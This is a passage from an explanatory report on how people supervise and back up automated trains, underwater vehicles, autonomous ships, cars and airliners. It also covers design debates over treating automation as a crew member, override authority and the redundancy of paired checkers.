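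In this design, the train has usually stopped before the handover begins, so the remote operator can spend a minute working out what is happening. A pilot taking over from a colleague may not have that time. The operator also doesn't need to have been watching the train beforehand. In *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, Naumann and Dreßler discuss making the role an on-call job, in which operators do other useful railway work until an alarm alerts them to a train that needs attention. This arrangement would not suit a pilot monitoring, who has to watch the flight continuously.

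The arrangement depends on the automation recognising that it has reached its limits. Brandenburger bases his proposal on the train detecting a situation it cannot handle and requesting help. An operator on call can do little about problems the automation misses. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the train does not request help, and the remote operator has no reason to look at the video.

Some problems also need someone on board to handle them. DLR has developed a role called "train attendant plus", for an attendant with extra training who could drive the train from a tablet during a disruption, and has tested such a tablet on public track. The attendant could also inspect the train while the remote operator advises from the control room. That pairing would restore some of the mutual checking of a two-person crew, but only after something had gone wrong.

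A GoA4 train has no attendant to ask for help, so if the remote operator cannot fix a fault, technicians have to travel to the train, which could take a long time on a rural line. Naumann and Dreßler therefore expect GoA4 on main lines to begin with short trips, such as moving an empty train from where it is parked to its first station. On a metro, help is usually closer, and other trains can bring staff to the next station.

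Brandenburger also says the law currently requires people to supervise railway operation, and he warns against making them responsible for actions the machine carries out. A remote operator who is responsible for thirty trains but sees only those that send a request for help would be in that position. The proposed US rules for drone fleets avoid part of this problem by moving responsibility to the company.

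### The ROV control room

A remotely operated underwater vehicle (ROV) has the best communication link of any uncrewed vehicle discussed here because a cable connects it to the surface. The cable carries power and commands down to the vehicle and returns video and measurements, according to JNCC, which advises the UK government on nature conservation. The pilot can therefore steer continuously and see the result almost at once.

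The pilot and co-pilot of a large ROV often sit side by side in a control room on the ship. The pilot flies the vehicle while the co-pilot works its mechanical arms, manages the cable or follows its position on a sonar display. They may swap seats during a long dive. Both can see the same video, so the co-pilot can warn the pilot if the cable is about to snag on a pipe. This arrangement is one of the closest matches to an airline crew outside aviation, because two qualified people share one vehicle and either can take the controls.

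The crew size for a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) depends on the vehicle's size and the task, and was not copied from the rule that airliners have two pilots. The smallest ROVs JNCC describes weigh less than 10 kg and need only one pilot, while teams of pilots operate Isis, a large research ROV. A second person is most useful when there is too much work for one, for example when the pilot has to hold position in a current while somebody else turns a valve with a mechanical arm.

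Industry guidance addresses staffing partly by setting out what people in each job need to be able to do. For ROV jobs, the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade association for offshore contractors, does this in its *Guidance on competence assurance and assessment* (2025). In April 2025 IMCA added a grade of "Remote Pilot", which suggests that ROV control is moving away from the ship as well. A remote pilot's commands would travel over a satellite or mobile link before reaching the cable, so the crew might again have to deal with delays and lost connections.

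Losing an ROV is expensive but usually endangers nobody. Work near divers is an exception. IMCA's *Remotely operated vehicle intervention during diving operations* (2020) lists entanglement, entrapment and collision among the main hazards, and also mentions electrocution and injury from the vehicle's arms. Near divers, the ROV pilot must coordinate with the people supervising the dive, because a movement that is safe for the vehicle could trap a diver's air supply. Having a second person who can notice a problem and speak up matters here for much the same reason as in a cockpit.

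### AUVs and the acoustic link

The supervisor of an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has to communicate with it by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. A message from an AUV three kilometres away takes two seconds to arrive, and a reply takes another two. A vehicle moving at two metres per second would travel eight metres before the reply arrived, even if the supervisor answered instantly.

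Low bandwidth is an even bigger obstacle to live supervision. Over several kilometres, acoustic modems typically carry from under a hundred to a few thousand bits per second. Short-range modems can reach tens of thousands over a few hundred metres, but even modest live video needs roughly a million. At 5,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take 160 seconds to send, and the AUV would travel 320 metres in that time. Noise, echoes and layers of water at different temperatures can reduce the rate further or break the link.

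The supervisor can therefore receive a short report of position, depth and battery charge, and send a simple command such as "return" or "surface". Nobody can watch the seabed through the AUV's camera and steer around a rock, so people have to make most of the decisions when they plan the mission, before launch.

The planners choose a route, a depth and a minimum height above the seabed. They also write abort rules that the vehicle applies on its own. An AUV might end its survey if it detects a leak, if its battery falls below a set charge, if it goes too deep or if it has not reached a waypoint by a certain time. It may then stop its motor and release a weight to float to the surface, where it can report its position by satellite.

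A sensitive leak detector may abort a good mission and waste a day of ship time, but a less sensitive one may miss a leak and lose the vehicle. The right response can also depend on the location, so copying abort rules from an earlier mission could be dangerous. Floating up is usually safe in open water, but it would leave an AUV trapped beneath sea ice, and in a shipping lane it could put the vehicle in front of a ship.

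Mutual checking is still possible, but mostly before the dive. A colleague can review the plan and ask what the vehicle would do if a current pushed it off course. This resembles an airline briefing, except that pilots can revise their plan together in flight, while AUV planners have to anticipate the problem or accept the vehicle's preset response.

A crewed submersible has a pilot on board and a controller on the surface who tracks the dive and talks to the pilot by underwater telephone. The controller can advise the pilot or order an end to the dive, but cannot steer the vehicle.

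### Three levels of supervision at sea

An uncrewed boat on the surface can communicate by radio and satellite, so its operators have more choice about how closely to watch it. The *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, a US group concerned with ocean-monitoring equipment, distinguishes three levels of supervision.

In attended operation, somebody watches the boat continuously and is ready to act, which requires constant data from it. In monitored operation, the operator does other work, checks the boat at regular intervals and relies partly on its alarms. The link must still be good enough for remote piloting, and the boat must be close enough for help to reach it. In independent operation, people review the boat's status only periodically and depend largely on its alarms. The boat may be too far away, or its link too weak, for anyone to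 steer it or reach it in time.

ACT treats supervision and automation separately, so a boat that can follow a survey route by itself may still have a person watching it continuously. One of ACT's examples is a 20-foot survey boat, working ten nautical miles offshore in light traffic, that can follow a list of objectives and display information about its own condition but cannot raise an alarm. Under ACT's definitions, someone would have to check that display often, because the boat could navigate well while its engine overheated unnoticed.

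These levels also apply to other vehicles. The pilot monitoring in an airliner does attended operation, and DLR's on-call train operator does something close to independent operation when no train needs help. Calling both "supervisors" hides a large difference in what they are likely to notice.

### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, known as the MASS Code. It covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will gain experience with it before IMO develops a mandatory version. IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

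IMO earlier sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy. In IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, a degree-two ship is remotely controlled with seafarers on board, a degree-three ship is remotely controlled with nobody on board, and a degree-four ship makes its own decisions. Shipping Australia (2026), an industry association, explains that the new code instead treats each function separately. A single degree would poorly describe a ship that navigates automatically in open water, has a remote operator for the approach to port and carries engineers who look after its machinery throughout.

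IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) keeps the role of master, the person responsible for the ship. Every autonomous ship should have exactly one human master at a time, whatever the automation is doing, though several people may hold the role in turn during a voyage. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land if nobody is aboard, but should be on the ship if anyone else is.

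A ship could therefore have its master on board while a remote operator ashore steers it. This is a little like a captain monitoring while the first officer flies, except that the master and the operator are in different places and may have different information. The Code calls for clear lines of authority between people on board and ashore. It also rules out control from two places at once and requires both places to show which one has control. Airline pilots handle the same risk with a spoken exchange about who has control.

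A remote operator runs some or all of the ship's functions from the operations centre. The operator should have qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. By contrast, the proposed US rules for drone fleets would not require a flight coordinator to hold a pilot's certificate. The stricter requirement for ships seems reasonable because a remote operator may have to navigate a large ship among other vessels, although some of a seafarer's skills may be hard to use without feeling the ship move.

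The Code includes something close to a cross-check for voyage planning. The master has to verify and approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system can use it. The system should also be able to confirm to the master that it has received the plan correctly, much as a pilot reads back a controller's instruction. These checks protect against a wrong route at the start of a voyage, but they do less for an avoidance manoeuvre near other ships, which the automation may have to choose quickly.

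People responsible for the ship's operation should be able to understand the automation's output, supervise it and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Under the Code, these people should always be ready to take over an automatic function, but they should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. These aims can conflict, since an operator watching several quiet ships may be ready according to the staffing plan but still need minutes to understand the situation in a crowded strait.

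IMO leaves the number of ships each operator may supervise to the approval process. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate minimum-staffing document for each one and a plan for covering all the watches together. If a centre with approval for one ship adds a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Screens that show alarms from several ships should sort them by ship, and operators should be able to pass some ships to another workstation. Passing ships to another workstation addresses simultaneous emergencies more directly than a limit on ships per operator would, provided that a qualified colleague is free there.

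If the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The Code allows for several fallback states because no single response suits every failure, and it requires the ship to notify the crew and remote operators when it enters one. A ship that loses its link in the open ocean could hold its position, but one in a narrow channel might have to keep moving until it has room to stop.

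### Drivers, fallback-ready users and remote assistants

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. The levels differ in whether the driver or the system steers, brakes and watches the road, and in which of them responds when the automation cannot continue.

Up to Level 2, a person in the driver's seat is the driver, even if the car controls both its steering and its speed. The driver has to watch the road continuously and correct the automation's mistakes. This is close to the GoA2 train driver's job, but cars have no general equivalent of ATP. Automatic emergency braking can prevent some collisions, but a car has no signalling system to show how far the road ahead is clear.

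At Level 3, the automation does all the driving within set conditions, such as on a motorway. The person becomes a fallback-ready user, who may stop watching the road but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The user must also respond to an obvious vehicle failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. Under the UN regulation for automated lane keeping, the car normally gives the person at least ten seconds to respond before it begins a stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time.

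A fallback-ready user is a much weaker backup than a pilot monitoring, who should already know the aircraft's position, speed and intended path. A user who has been reading email must first work out why they need to take over. Relying on that user is reasonable only if the automation can keep driving safely until they take over and can stop the car if they don't respond.

At Level 4, the automation must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if the car leaves the conditions it can handle, so people in the car can be passengers. Level 5 extends this to all the roads and conditions a human driver could manage. Companies testing such cars often put a trained test driver behind the wheel, who must watch continuously. Uber's test driver failed to do this before a fatal crash in 2018.

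J3016 also distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which the car keeps control of its own motion. Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane. The car stops and sends images to a remote assistant, who confirms that the van is parked and suggests a path around it. The car then decides when the path is clear and drives it. If a cyclist appears, the car has to brake by itself.

The closest car equivalent of a two-pilot crew is probably a driving lesson. The instructor watches the same road as the learner, can question what the learner is doing and can use a second brake. A remote assistant can do none of these things for most of the journey.

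### Time to intervene and a safe place to stop

A person outside a vehicle can prevent a collision only if there is time for the whole response:

time before it is too late > time for the warning to arrive + time to notice and understand it + time for the command to reach the vehicle

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car must start braking within half a second. A remote driver might need a second just to react, and network delay would add to that. The car therefore has to brake on its own, regardless of the remote person's title.

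Two ships three nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, will meet in six minutes. A remote operator who is already following the situation could work out a safe turn in that time. But large ships respond slowly. International manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop from full speed, which is three kilometres for a 200-metre vessel. An operator who spends four of the six minutes reading alarms may have no useful options left.

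Once a vehicle is in a safe resting state, the time a person has to respond can grow from seconds to hours, so on-call roles suit a stopped train or a car waiting behind a van better than the same vehicles at speed. The table compares the vehicles' links and resting states, and the roles these make practical.

| Vehicle | Link to people outside | Usual resting state | When that state is unsafe | Practical human role |
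|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Radio, with signalling built into the line | Stopped on the track | Fire in a tunnel, or passengers stuck for hours | Remote operator on call, with an attendant for physical work |
| ROV | Cable with live video | Holding position or back on the ship | Close to divers, or with a tangled cable | Pilot in continuous control, often with a co-pilot |
| AUV | Slow acoustic messages | Floating at the surface | Under ice or in a shipping lane | Mission planner, with occasional checks |
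| Cargo ship | Radio and satellite | Holding position or at anchor | In a narrow channel or a storm | Master and remote operator, with time to act if alerted early |
| Driverless car | Mobile network | Stopped, preferably off the road | In a fast lane or on a level crossing | Remote assistant after the car has stopped or slowed |
| Airliner | Radio and satellite | On the ground after landing | None, once safely clear of the runway | Two pilots on board |

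Stopping is not always safe, even for a train. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually better to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. Either the automation needs enough information to avoid an ordinary emergency stop, or someone in the control room has to prevent it.

If the only pilot at an airliner's controls became incapacitated, a remote assistant could not tell the aircraft to stop and wait for help. Regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes on which the nearest suitable airport is three hours away on one engine. During such a diversion, a person or an automated system has to control the aircraft, manage its fuel, choose an airport and land.

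## Arguments for and against treating automation as a crew member

An airliner cannot stop and wait for help, so a machine that replaced its second pilot would have to do that pilot's work in flight. Some researchers think designers can achieve this with automation that behaves like a good crew member. Others object that the comparison exaggerates what machines can do and blurs who is responsible for them. This dispute over words rests on two practical questions: how many of the second pilot's jobs the machine can do, and whether the pilot or the machine prevails when they conflict.

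### CRM for automated teammates

Human-autonomy teaming means designing automation to communicate, share plans and back people up as a teammate would. Shively and colleagues argue that its designers face the same problem that led airlines to create CRM, which was how to make full use of everyone on the flight deck. They call automation brittle because it works well in the conditions its designers planned for but can fail badly outside them. A pilot who knows what the automation is doing and can supply facts it lacks may be able to prevent such a failure.

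Two-way communication is one half of their proposal. On most flight decks, a pilot sets a target and the automation displays what it is doing. Under the proposal, the pilot and the automation would also exchange information, options and reasons. If a passenger fell ill, the automation could list nearby airports with its confidence in each. The pilot might know that one city has a better hospital, and would need a way to enter that fact so the automation could rank the airports again.

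The other half is the working agreement, a set of goals, procedures and duties that people write in advance and can activate quickly in flight. Duties can depend on conditions. For example, Shively and colleagues outline an agreement under which the automation follows a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, then prompts the pilot to confirm that it should continue. The table expands that outline into a full agreement, with invented figures, for a flight on which one pilot is resting.

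| Item | Agreement for following a route in cruise |
|---|---|
| Goal | Follow the cleared route and stay at least 20 nautical miles from storms |
| Automation's tasks | Steer, hold the altitude and scan the route ahead for storms |
| Pilot's tasks | Talk to controllers, approve every change of route and enter hazards the sensors cannot detect |
| What the automation may do alone | Change speed by up to 10 knots |
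| When it must alert the pilot | When a storm is within 20 nautical miles of the route ahead, with two alternative routes and the fuel and time for each |
| When it must stay silent | When a new route would save less than two minutes |
| If the pilot does not answer | Repeat the alert after 15 seconds and wake the resting pilot after 30 |
| How the agreement ends | The pilot presses a button or takes the controls, and a display lists the tasks the automation has stopped doing |

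An agreement like this divides the work before anyone is busy. Airline procedures do the same for human crews, which is why two pilots who have never met can fly together. The rule about staying silent keeps the automation from overwhelming the pilot with suggestions, such as a new best route whenever the wind shifts.

But the agreement covers only situations that its writers foresaw, and its conditions take effect only if the sensors detect them. If the weather radar underestimates a storm, nothing triggers the automation to alert anyone. Human crews also depend on written procedures, but either pilot can notice that the situation no longer fits them.

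Shively and colleagues also consider what each skill taught in CRM courses would require of a machine. In 2018, automation typically could not evaluate a course of action that a pilot suggested, give reasons for its own suggestion or compare the two. They propose a "scratch pad" on which the pilot could enter a possible diversion and see the predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk. Briefings are harder to reproduce because a crew's worries about a particular approach, unlike the flight plan, are not already in digital form.

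Another difficulty is that if the automation detects that the pilot is overloaded and takes over a task without notice, the pilot may not know who is doing it. Announcing the handover would solve that, but it would interrupt the pilot at a bad moment. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the pilot start the handover with a spoken command or a button. This keeps the pilot informed, but relies on an overloaded person to ask for help.

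Their paper is a design argument and reports no trial of its own. It makes a good case that automation should explain itself better, but it does not show that a pilot working with such automation would perform as well as two pilots.

### Hard and soft protection

Car designers face a similar choice about how much authority to give a machine. *Driving automation*, by Young, Stanton and Harris, compares two approaches from aviation. Airbus uses hard protection on its fly-by-wire aircraft. In normal operation, the computers will not let a pilot stall the aircraft or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, which is a little like a colleague taking the controls. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, a little like a colleague objecting, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed the limit.

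Hard limits on pilots' control inputs help in some emergencies, and letting pilots exceed the limits helps in others. If a pilot pulls back in panic after a collision warning, an Airbus can add thrust and climb without stalling. But in 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet after an engine failure. Young and colleagues point out that its crew recovered with control inputs that hard limits would have blocked, though they concede that such limits might have prevented the dive.

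Young and colleagues also counted the accidents that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft over 20 years. They classified nine as related to automation, six involving Airbus and three Boeing. They call the comparison coarse because it does not adjust for the number of aircraft or flights. The numbers are also small. If each accident had been equally likely to involve either manufacturer, Airbus would still have had six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time. In *Driving aviation forward; Contrasting driving automation and aviation automation*, Banks, Plant and Stanton conclude that no evidence shows either approach to be better.

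For cars, Young and colleagues suggest a more useful test based on whether the machine needs to interpret the situation. Anti-lock brakes can respond to a skidding wheel regardless of where the driver wants to go, so hard protection suits them. An automatic speed limiter is riskier because a driver overtaking a slow vehicle may need to exceed the limit for a few seconds to avoid an oncoming car, and the limiter could treat this as ordinary speeding and prevent it.

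They then propose applying CRM to the design of the car itself. The automation would share information with the driver, help resolve conflicts and adapt to the driver's habits, as a human co-pilot might. In one of their examples, the radar used for adaptive cruise control would instead show the driver how soon the car would reach the vehicle ahead, which people judge poorly. The driver would still brake. This is a good use of the radar, but a designer could build such an instrument without thinking of the car as a teammate.

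### The "chatty co-driver"

Eriksson and Stanton's *The Chatty Co-Driver* focuses on communication between the car and its driver. In a related book chapter, they describe the automation as a co-driver whose task is to keep the driver from misunderstanding the vehicle's state. They borrow rules for this from the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation, published in 1975. A speaker should give enough information but no more, say only what the evidence supports, keep to what is relevant now, and be brief and clear.

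Suppose a self-driving car approaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear. The message "take over" would give the driver too little information, and a list of every sensor reading would give too much. "Lane markings end in 500 metres, please steer" lets the driver know what is about to change, when, and what to do. This message is useful only if the car displays it before leaving the lane.

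*When communication breaks down or what was that?* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2015) applies the maxims to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, into the Atlantic. Ice probably blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot then disconnected. No message on the pilots' display identified the sensors as the cause, and one message about maximum speed could have suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. A stall warning stopped after about three seconds, although the pilot was still pulling the nose up.

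Eriksson and Stanton think better messages might have allowed the crew to recover. This is plausible, but an analysis of one accident after the event cannot test it. The co-driver idea is also limited because clear wording helps only when the system has sound information to pass on. In this accident, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings they needed for it.

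Grice's maxims cover only part of a crew member's work. A well-designed message can prepare a driver to take over, but it doesn't mean the car has checked the driver's decisions or that the driver can check the car's.

### The horse and rider

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) compares automation to a horse instead of a second person. In its example, a cyclist crossing a crowded park has to stop to read a map, but a policeman on a horse can read one while riding because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. The policeman also feels what the horse is doing through the reins and the saddle. If the horse becomes unsure, it slows down and draws the rider's attention back.

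A vehicle built on this model would communicate mainly by touch, for instance through a joystick or steering wheel that pushes back. With a "tight rein", the person controls the vehicle closely and the automation assists. With a "loose rein", the vehicle mostly steers itself while the person keeps a hand on the control. The person can feel a turn begin and take more control by gripping harder.

*Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes a prototype for cars. Sensors measure the driver's grip, and a third setting, "secured rein", allows the driver to let go completely on suitable roads. The button for "tight rein" hands the steering to the driver, but if the driver presses it with both hands off the control, the system gives a warning and holds back the change. If the driver does not respond after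 the automation reaches its limits, the car performs a manoeuvre to reduce the risk.

The prototype also needs a way to resolve conflicts. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, averaging the two would send the car straight into it. Baltzer and colleagues use the term "arbitration" for the negotiation that settles such conflicts, which can take place through forces on the steering wheel, sounds and displays. Warnings must come early enough to prevent a crash, but drivers learn to ignore them if they come too early or too often.

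Other designs involve the person less directly in steering. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares the horse model with a second concept, Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver delegates whole manoeuvres through a special interface. Delegating a manoeuvre this way is closer to selecting a heading on an airliner's autopilot.

The horse model suits handovers well because the person never fully loses touch with the vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues are also modest about what machines can do, warning that riding takes a lot of training, that horses need watching, and that engineers were far from building anything as capable as a horse. The model is less useful when a decision is wrong, because a horse may refuse to jump a ditch but cannot object that the rider is going to the wrong town.

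### Objections to the teammate model

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues described what teamwork requires in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). In their account, people who work together enter into a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to warn each other if they can't continue. They must be able to predict each other's actions and to redirect each other. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and must repair it when it breaks down.

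Automation can partly meet some of these conditions. An autopilot is often predictable, a pilot can redirect it, and an alarm can announce that it has disconnected. But the alarm sounds only in circumstances its designers anticipated, whereas a first officer who feels unwell can say so without a rule that covers the particular symptoms. Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation then existing or foreseeable could fully enter into the kind of compact people make with each other.

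Machines have become much better at conversation since 2004, which should make it easier to question them and correct misunderstandings. Fluent speech does not commit a machine to a shared task, however, and could lead a pilot to assume abilities that the machine lacks. Klein and colleagues also recognised that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. Young and colleagues want a car to adjust to its driver's personality, but drivers may find it harder to predict a car that behaves differently for each of them.

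*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) studies the cockpit as a single cognitive system made up of people, instruments and procedures. Before landing, the crew works out the aircraft's weight and finds the matching speeds on a printed card. The pilots set markers, called speed bugs, around their airspeed indicators, and during the approach they only have to compare a needle with a marker. The card and the markers therefore hold some of the cockpit's memory.

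The speed card is essential whether or not anyone calls it a teammate. On Hutchins's approach, a designer who removes a pilot has to find out which checks and memories disappear with that person, which could include hearing the same radio call as the other pilot or noticing a misplaced marker. His approach also supports part of the case for teaming, since it treats communication between people and equipment as central to safety. Banks and colleagues cite a similar analysis of Air France 447, which found that the crew, the cockpit and the aircraft's systems had all lost awareness of the situation.

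Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects more directly to the word "teammate". In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control. He says one-dimensional scales of automation, such as Sheridan and Verplank's, wrongly assume that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture. On this view, a good flight-planning tool would calculate a great deal and still let the pilot easily inspect and change the result.

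The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) warns against personifying AI, to keep the responsibilities of people separate from the requirements that a system has to meet. To certify a program that its manufacturer calls a "co-pilot", a regulator still has to determine which functions it performs, in what conditions, and how often it fails. A human co-pilot's licence implies a wide range of abilities that the program might not have.

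Some designers take the opposite approach. Horizon's *Chatty Car*, a British research project, set out to design an "anthropomorphised" voice interface that would help people place the right amount of trust in automated vehicles. A natural voice might make a warning easier to understand, but it might also raise trust even if the car drove no better. Designers would need to compare people's trust with the car's reliability to find out whether this had happened.

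The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Shively and colleagues want automation to explain its suggestions and accept corrections, and Shneiderman would want the same from a tool. They differ mainly over whether comparing automation with a person helps or misleads designers. The comparison helps designers find functions they have left out, but it misleads when someone counts the machine as a second pilot without checking whether it can do each of the second pilot's jobs.

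### The second pilot's jobs, in both directions

Pilots do these five jobs for each other, so a machine has to be tested both as a helper and as something the person must help. Sharing workload is the easiest of the five for a machine. Autopilots already hold a course while the pilot talks to a controller, and they don't get tired. The person can take over the machine's work in return, but often only at a bad time. A pilot can take one or two tasks from a busy colleague, whereas automation that fails may return several at once, along with a fault to diagnose.

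A machine can catch errors well if it has a reliable standard to compare them with. Shively and colleagues give the example of two pilots who hear the same instruction differently, one as 27,000 feet and the other as 26,000. With a digital copy of the controller's message, a machine could check the altitude window against the correct figure every time. It could not do this for an instruction it never received. A person checking a machine that rarely fails has a harder job. Experiments on how much a second watcher helps give less reason for confidence than one might expect.

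Challenging a decision partly requires calculation. On United 173, a computer could have worked out the latest safe landing time from the remaining fuel and displayed it throughout the delay. But the captain might still have ignored it, just as he failed to act on the flight engineer's warnings. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit recordings and found that crew members did speak up during accidents, and that poor listening was an important part of the problem. Because the sample includes only accidents, it leaves out flights on which somebody spoke up, the captain listened and no accident followed. The findings still suggest that a machine that reliably gives warnings, as Shively and colleagues assume it will, would solve less than half of the problem.

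A person can challenge a machine's decision only if the machine shows it early enough, with reasons the person can check. The person may understand the purpose of the trip better than the machine does, as with the sick passenger. But if a system has compared thousands of possible routes, the pilot cannot repeat the comparison by hand and may have to judge the result by whether it looks reasonable.

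Machines could be good at detecting incapacitation because they can measure, throughout a flight, whether a pilot answers messages, moves the controls or keeps looking at the instruments. A false alarm could be serious if it allowed the automation to take control from a healthy pilot. Automation can also fail in a way that resembles subtle incapacitation, when a system keeps running on a faulty sensor or a frozen value. Its display may look normal, and the pilot can't check its condition by face or tone of voice, as they could with a human colleague. Regular self-tests and a separate monitor can help, though neither is certain to detect every fault.

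A machine that is already running and connected to the controls can take over quickly. Some small aircraft carry emergency systems that can choose an airport and land if the pilot becomes unresponsive. But a machine may be unavailable in the same emergency that overwhelms the pilot. On Air France 447, the loss of speed readings disconnected the autopilot and also confused the crew. A person who takes over from a machine needs the same preparation as a second pilot, and airline rules at least specify which pilot must monitor. Banks and colleagues point out that the driver of an automated car has no comparable, formally defined role, and that some drivers have taped drinks cans to the steering wheel to stop the car's reminders to hold it.

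### The redundancy calculation

The main safety argument for a second crew member is that two checkers should miss fewer errors than one. If each misses 1% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only once in 10,000 errors.

Two checkers' misses are rarely independent. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, provides formulas for cases in which one failure makes another more likely. An analyst judges the degree of dependence and uses them to calculate the chance that a second checker misses an error the first has missed. In the table, each checker misses 1% of errors when working alone.

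| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | Both miss | Errors missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19 × 0.01) ÷ 20 = 5.95% | 0.06% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 7 = 15.1% | 0.15% | 151 |
| High | (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 50.5% | 0.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 100% | 1% | 1,000 |

Under the formula for moderate dependence, the second checker is certain to repeat the first checker's miss in one case out of seven and works independently in the other six. Two people therefore miss about 15 times as many errors as they would if they always worked independently, but still far fewer than one person alone, who would miss 1,000 errors out of 100,000.

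Improving the second checker does little good if the dependence remains. If an engineer made the second checker ten times better, so that it missed only 0.1% of errors when working alone, a pair with moderate dependence would still miss about 0.14% of errors, compared with 0.15% before. With a second checker that missed 10% of errors but did so independently, the pair would miss 0.1%. A designer may gain more from giving a machine its own source of information than from making it more accurate with the information the pilot already uses.

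Swain and Guttmann developed the formulas for people in nuclear power plants, and the dependence levels rely on expert judgement, so the table does not measure pilots or software. It is useful for showing how strongly the result depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook.

### What makes a person and a machine independent

Two pilots are far from independent. They have similar training, attend the same briefing, get tired on the same night and read many of the same instruments. A junior pilot may accept a senior pilot's mistake. Both pilots can fixate on the same distraction, as the crew of Eastern 401 did on a landing-gear light.

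Automation avoids several of these problems. It does not get tired, defer to a captain or stop monitoring altitude to examine a light bulb. It can also catch errors that people often miss, such as a small, steady drift from the intended path. For these errors, a person and a machine may check each other more independently than two people would.

Pairing a pilot with automation also creates new ways for both to fail at once. If the pilot enters the wrong destination, the automation will accurately follow the wrong route. The pilot's display and the autopilot may rely on the same faulty sensor. A pilot who expects the automation to flag every problem may stop looking for the ones it misses, a tendency called automation bias. Every aircraft that uses the same software can also have the same fault, while two crews are unlikely to share every weakness.

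A single figure for dependence can hide these differences. Suppose the person and machine check independently for 90% of errors, but the other 10% come from bad data they share, so whenever one misses an error, the other does too. If each misses 1% of the errors in each group, about 0.11% of all errors will get past both. More than nine-tenths of those come from the shared data, so extra checks on everything else would barely change the total.

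The teammate model can lead the pilot and the automation into the same error. Shively and colleagues want the two to keep a shared understanding of the situation, which helps them coordinate, but if that understanding is based on one wrong number, both will be wrong. For important decisions, it would be better for the pilot to state a choice before seeing the machine's recommendation, and for the machine to calculate its answer from separate data where possible. They could then compare the results, much as in verbalize-verify-monitor. Railways apply part of this principle by separating the system that drives a train from the one that enforces its limits.

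### Who decides when they disagree

Independent checkers will sometimes disagree, and a vehicle needs a rule for what happens when they do. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* treats the driver and the automation as separate agents that can usefully check each other or interfere with each other. On a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in 1994, the pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot, which was in a mode for abandoning the landing, adjusted the tail to raise it. Young and colleagues attribute the conflict to a mismatch between the crew's intent and the automation's mode. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

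A human crew can resolve such conflicts without relying on strength. The captain has final authority, airlines can specify when the other pilot should take control, and the two can ask each other why they are doing something. For a machine, designers have to write the equivalent rule in advance, and it should depend on how much time is available. Automatic braking can't wait for an answer when a car is a second from hitting a pedestrian, but a pilot whose airliner is an hour from a storm has time to compare routes, so there is little reason to let the automation decide.

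Shively and colleagues expect the pilot to remain in command and ultimately responsible for the foreseeable future, but they suggest an exception. If a pilot left the planned route by a large margin without a plausible explanation, the automation might contact air traffic control or, in an extreme case, take over the aircraft. This could stop a pilot who intended to crash, but it could also lock out one who was avoiding a danger the sensors had missed. A programmer would also have decided beforehand what counted as plausible.

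The FAA's 2025 proposal for drone fleets and the IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships both keep responsibility with people or organisations rather than making the machine a responsible crew member, even where it makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions.

An override protects the person in charge only if they can use it in time. A pilot warned two seconds before impact has formal authority but no real choice, and blaming the pilot would do little to help investigators explain why the warning came so late. If the automation can block the pilot's commands, responsibility for the limits and their failures has to extend to the manufacturer that set them, the regulator that approved them and the airline that chose to operate the aircraft.

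## Simulator experiments that remove one pilot

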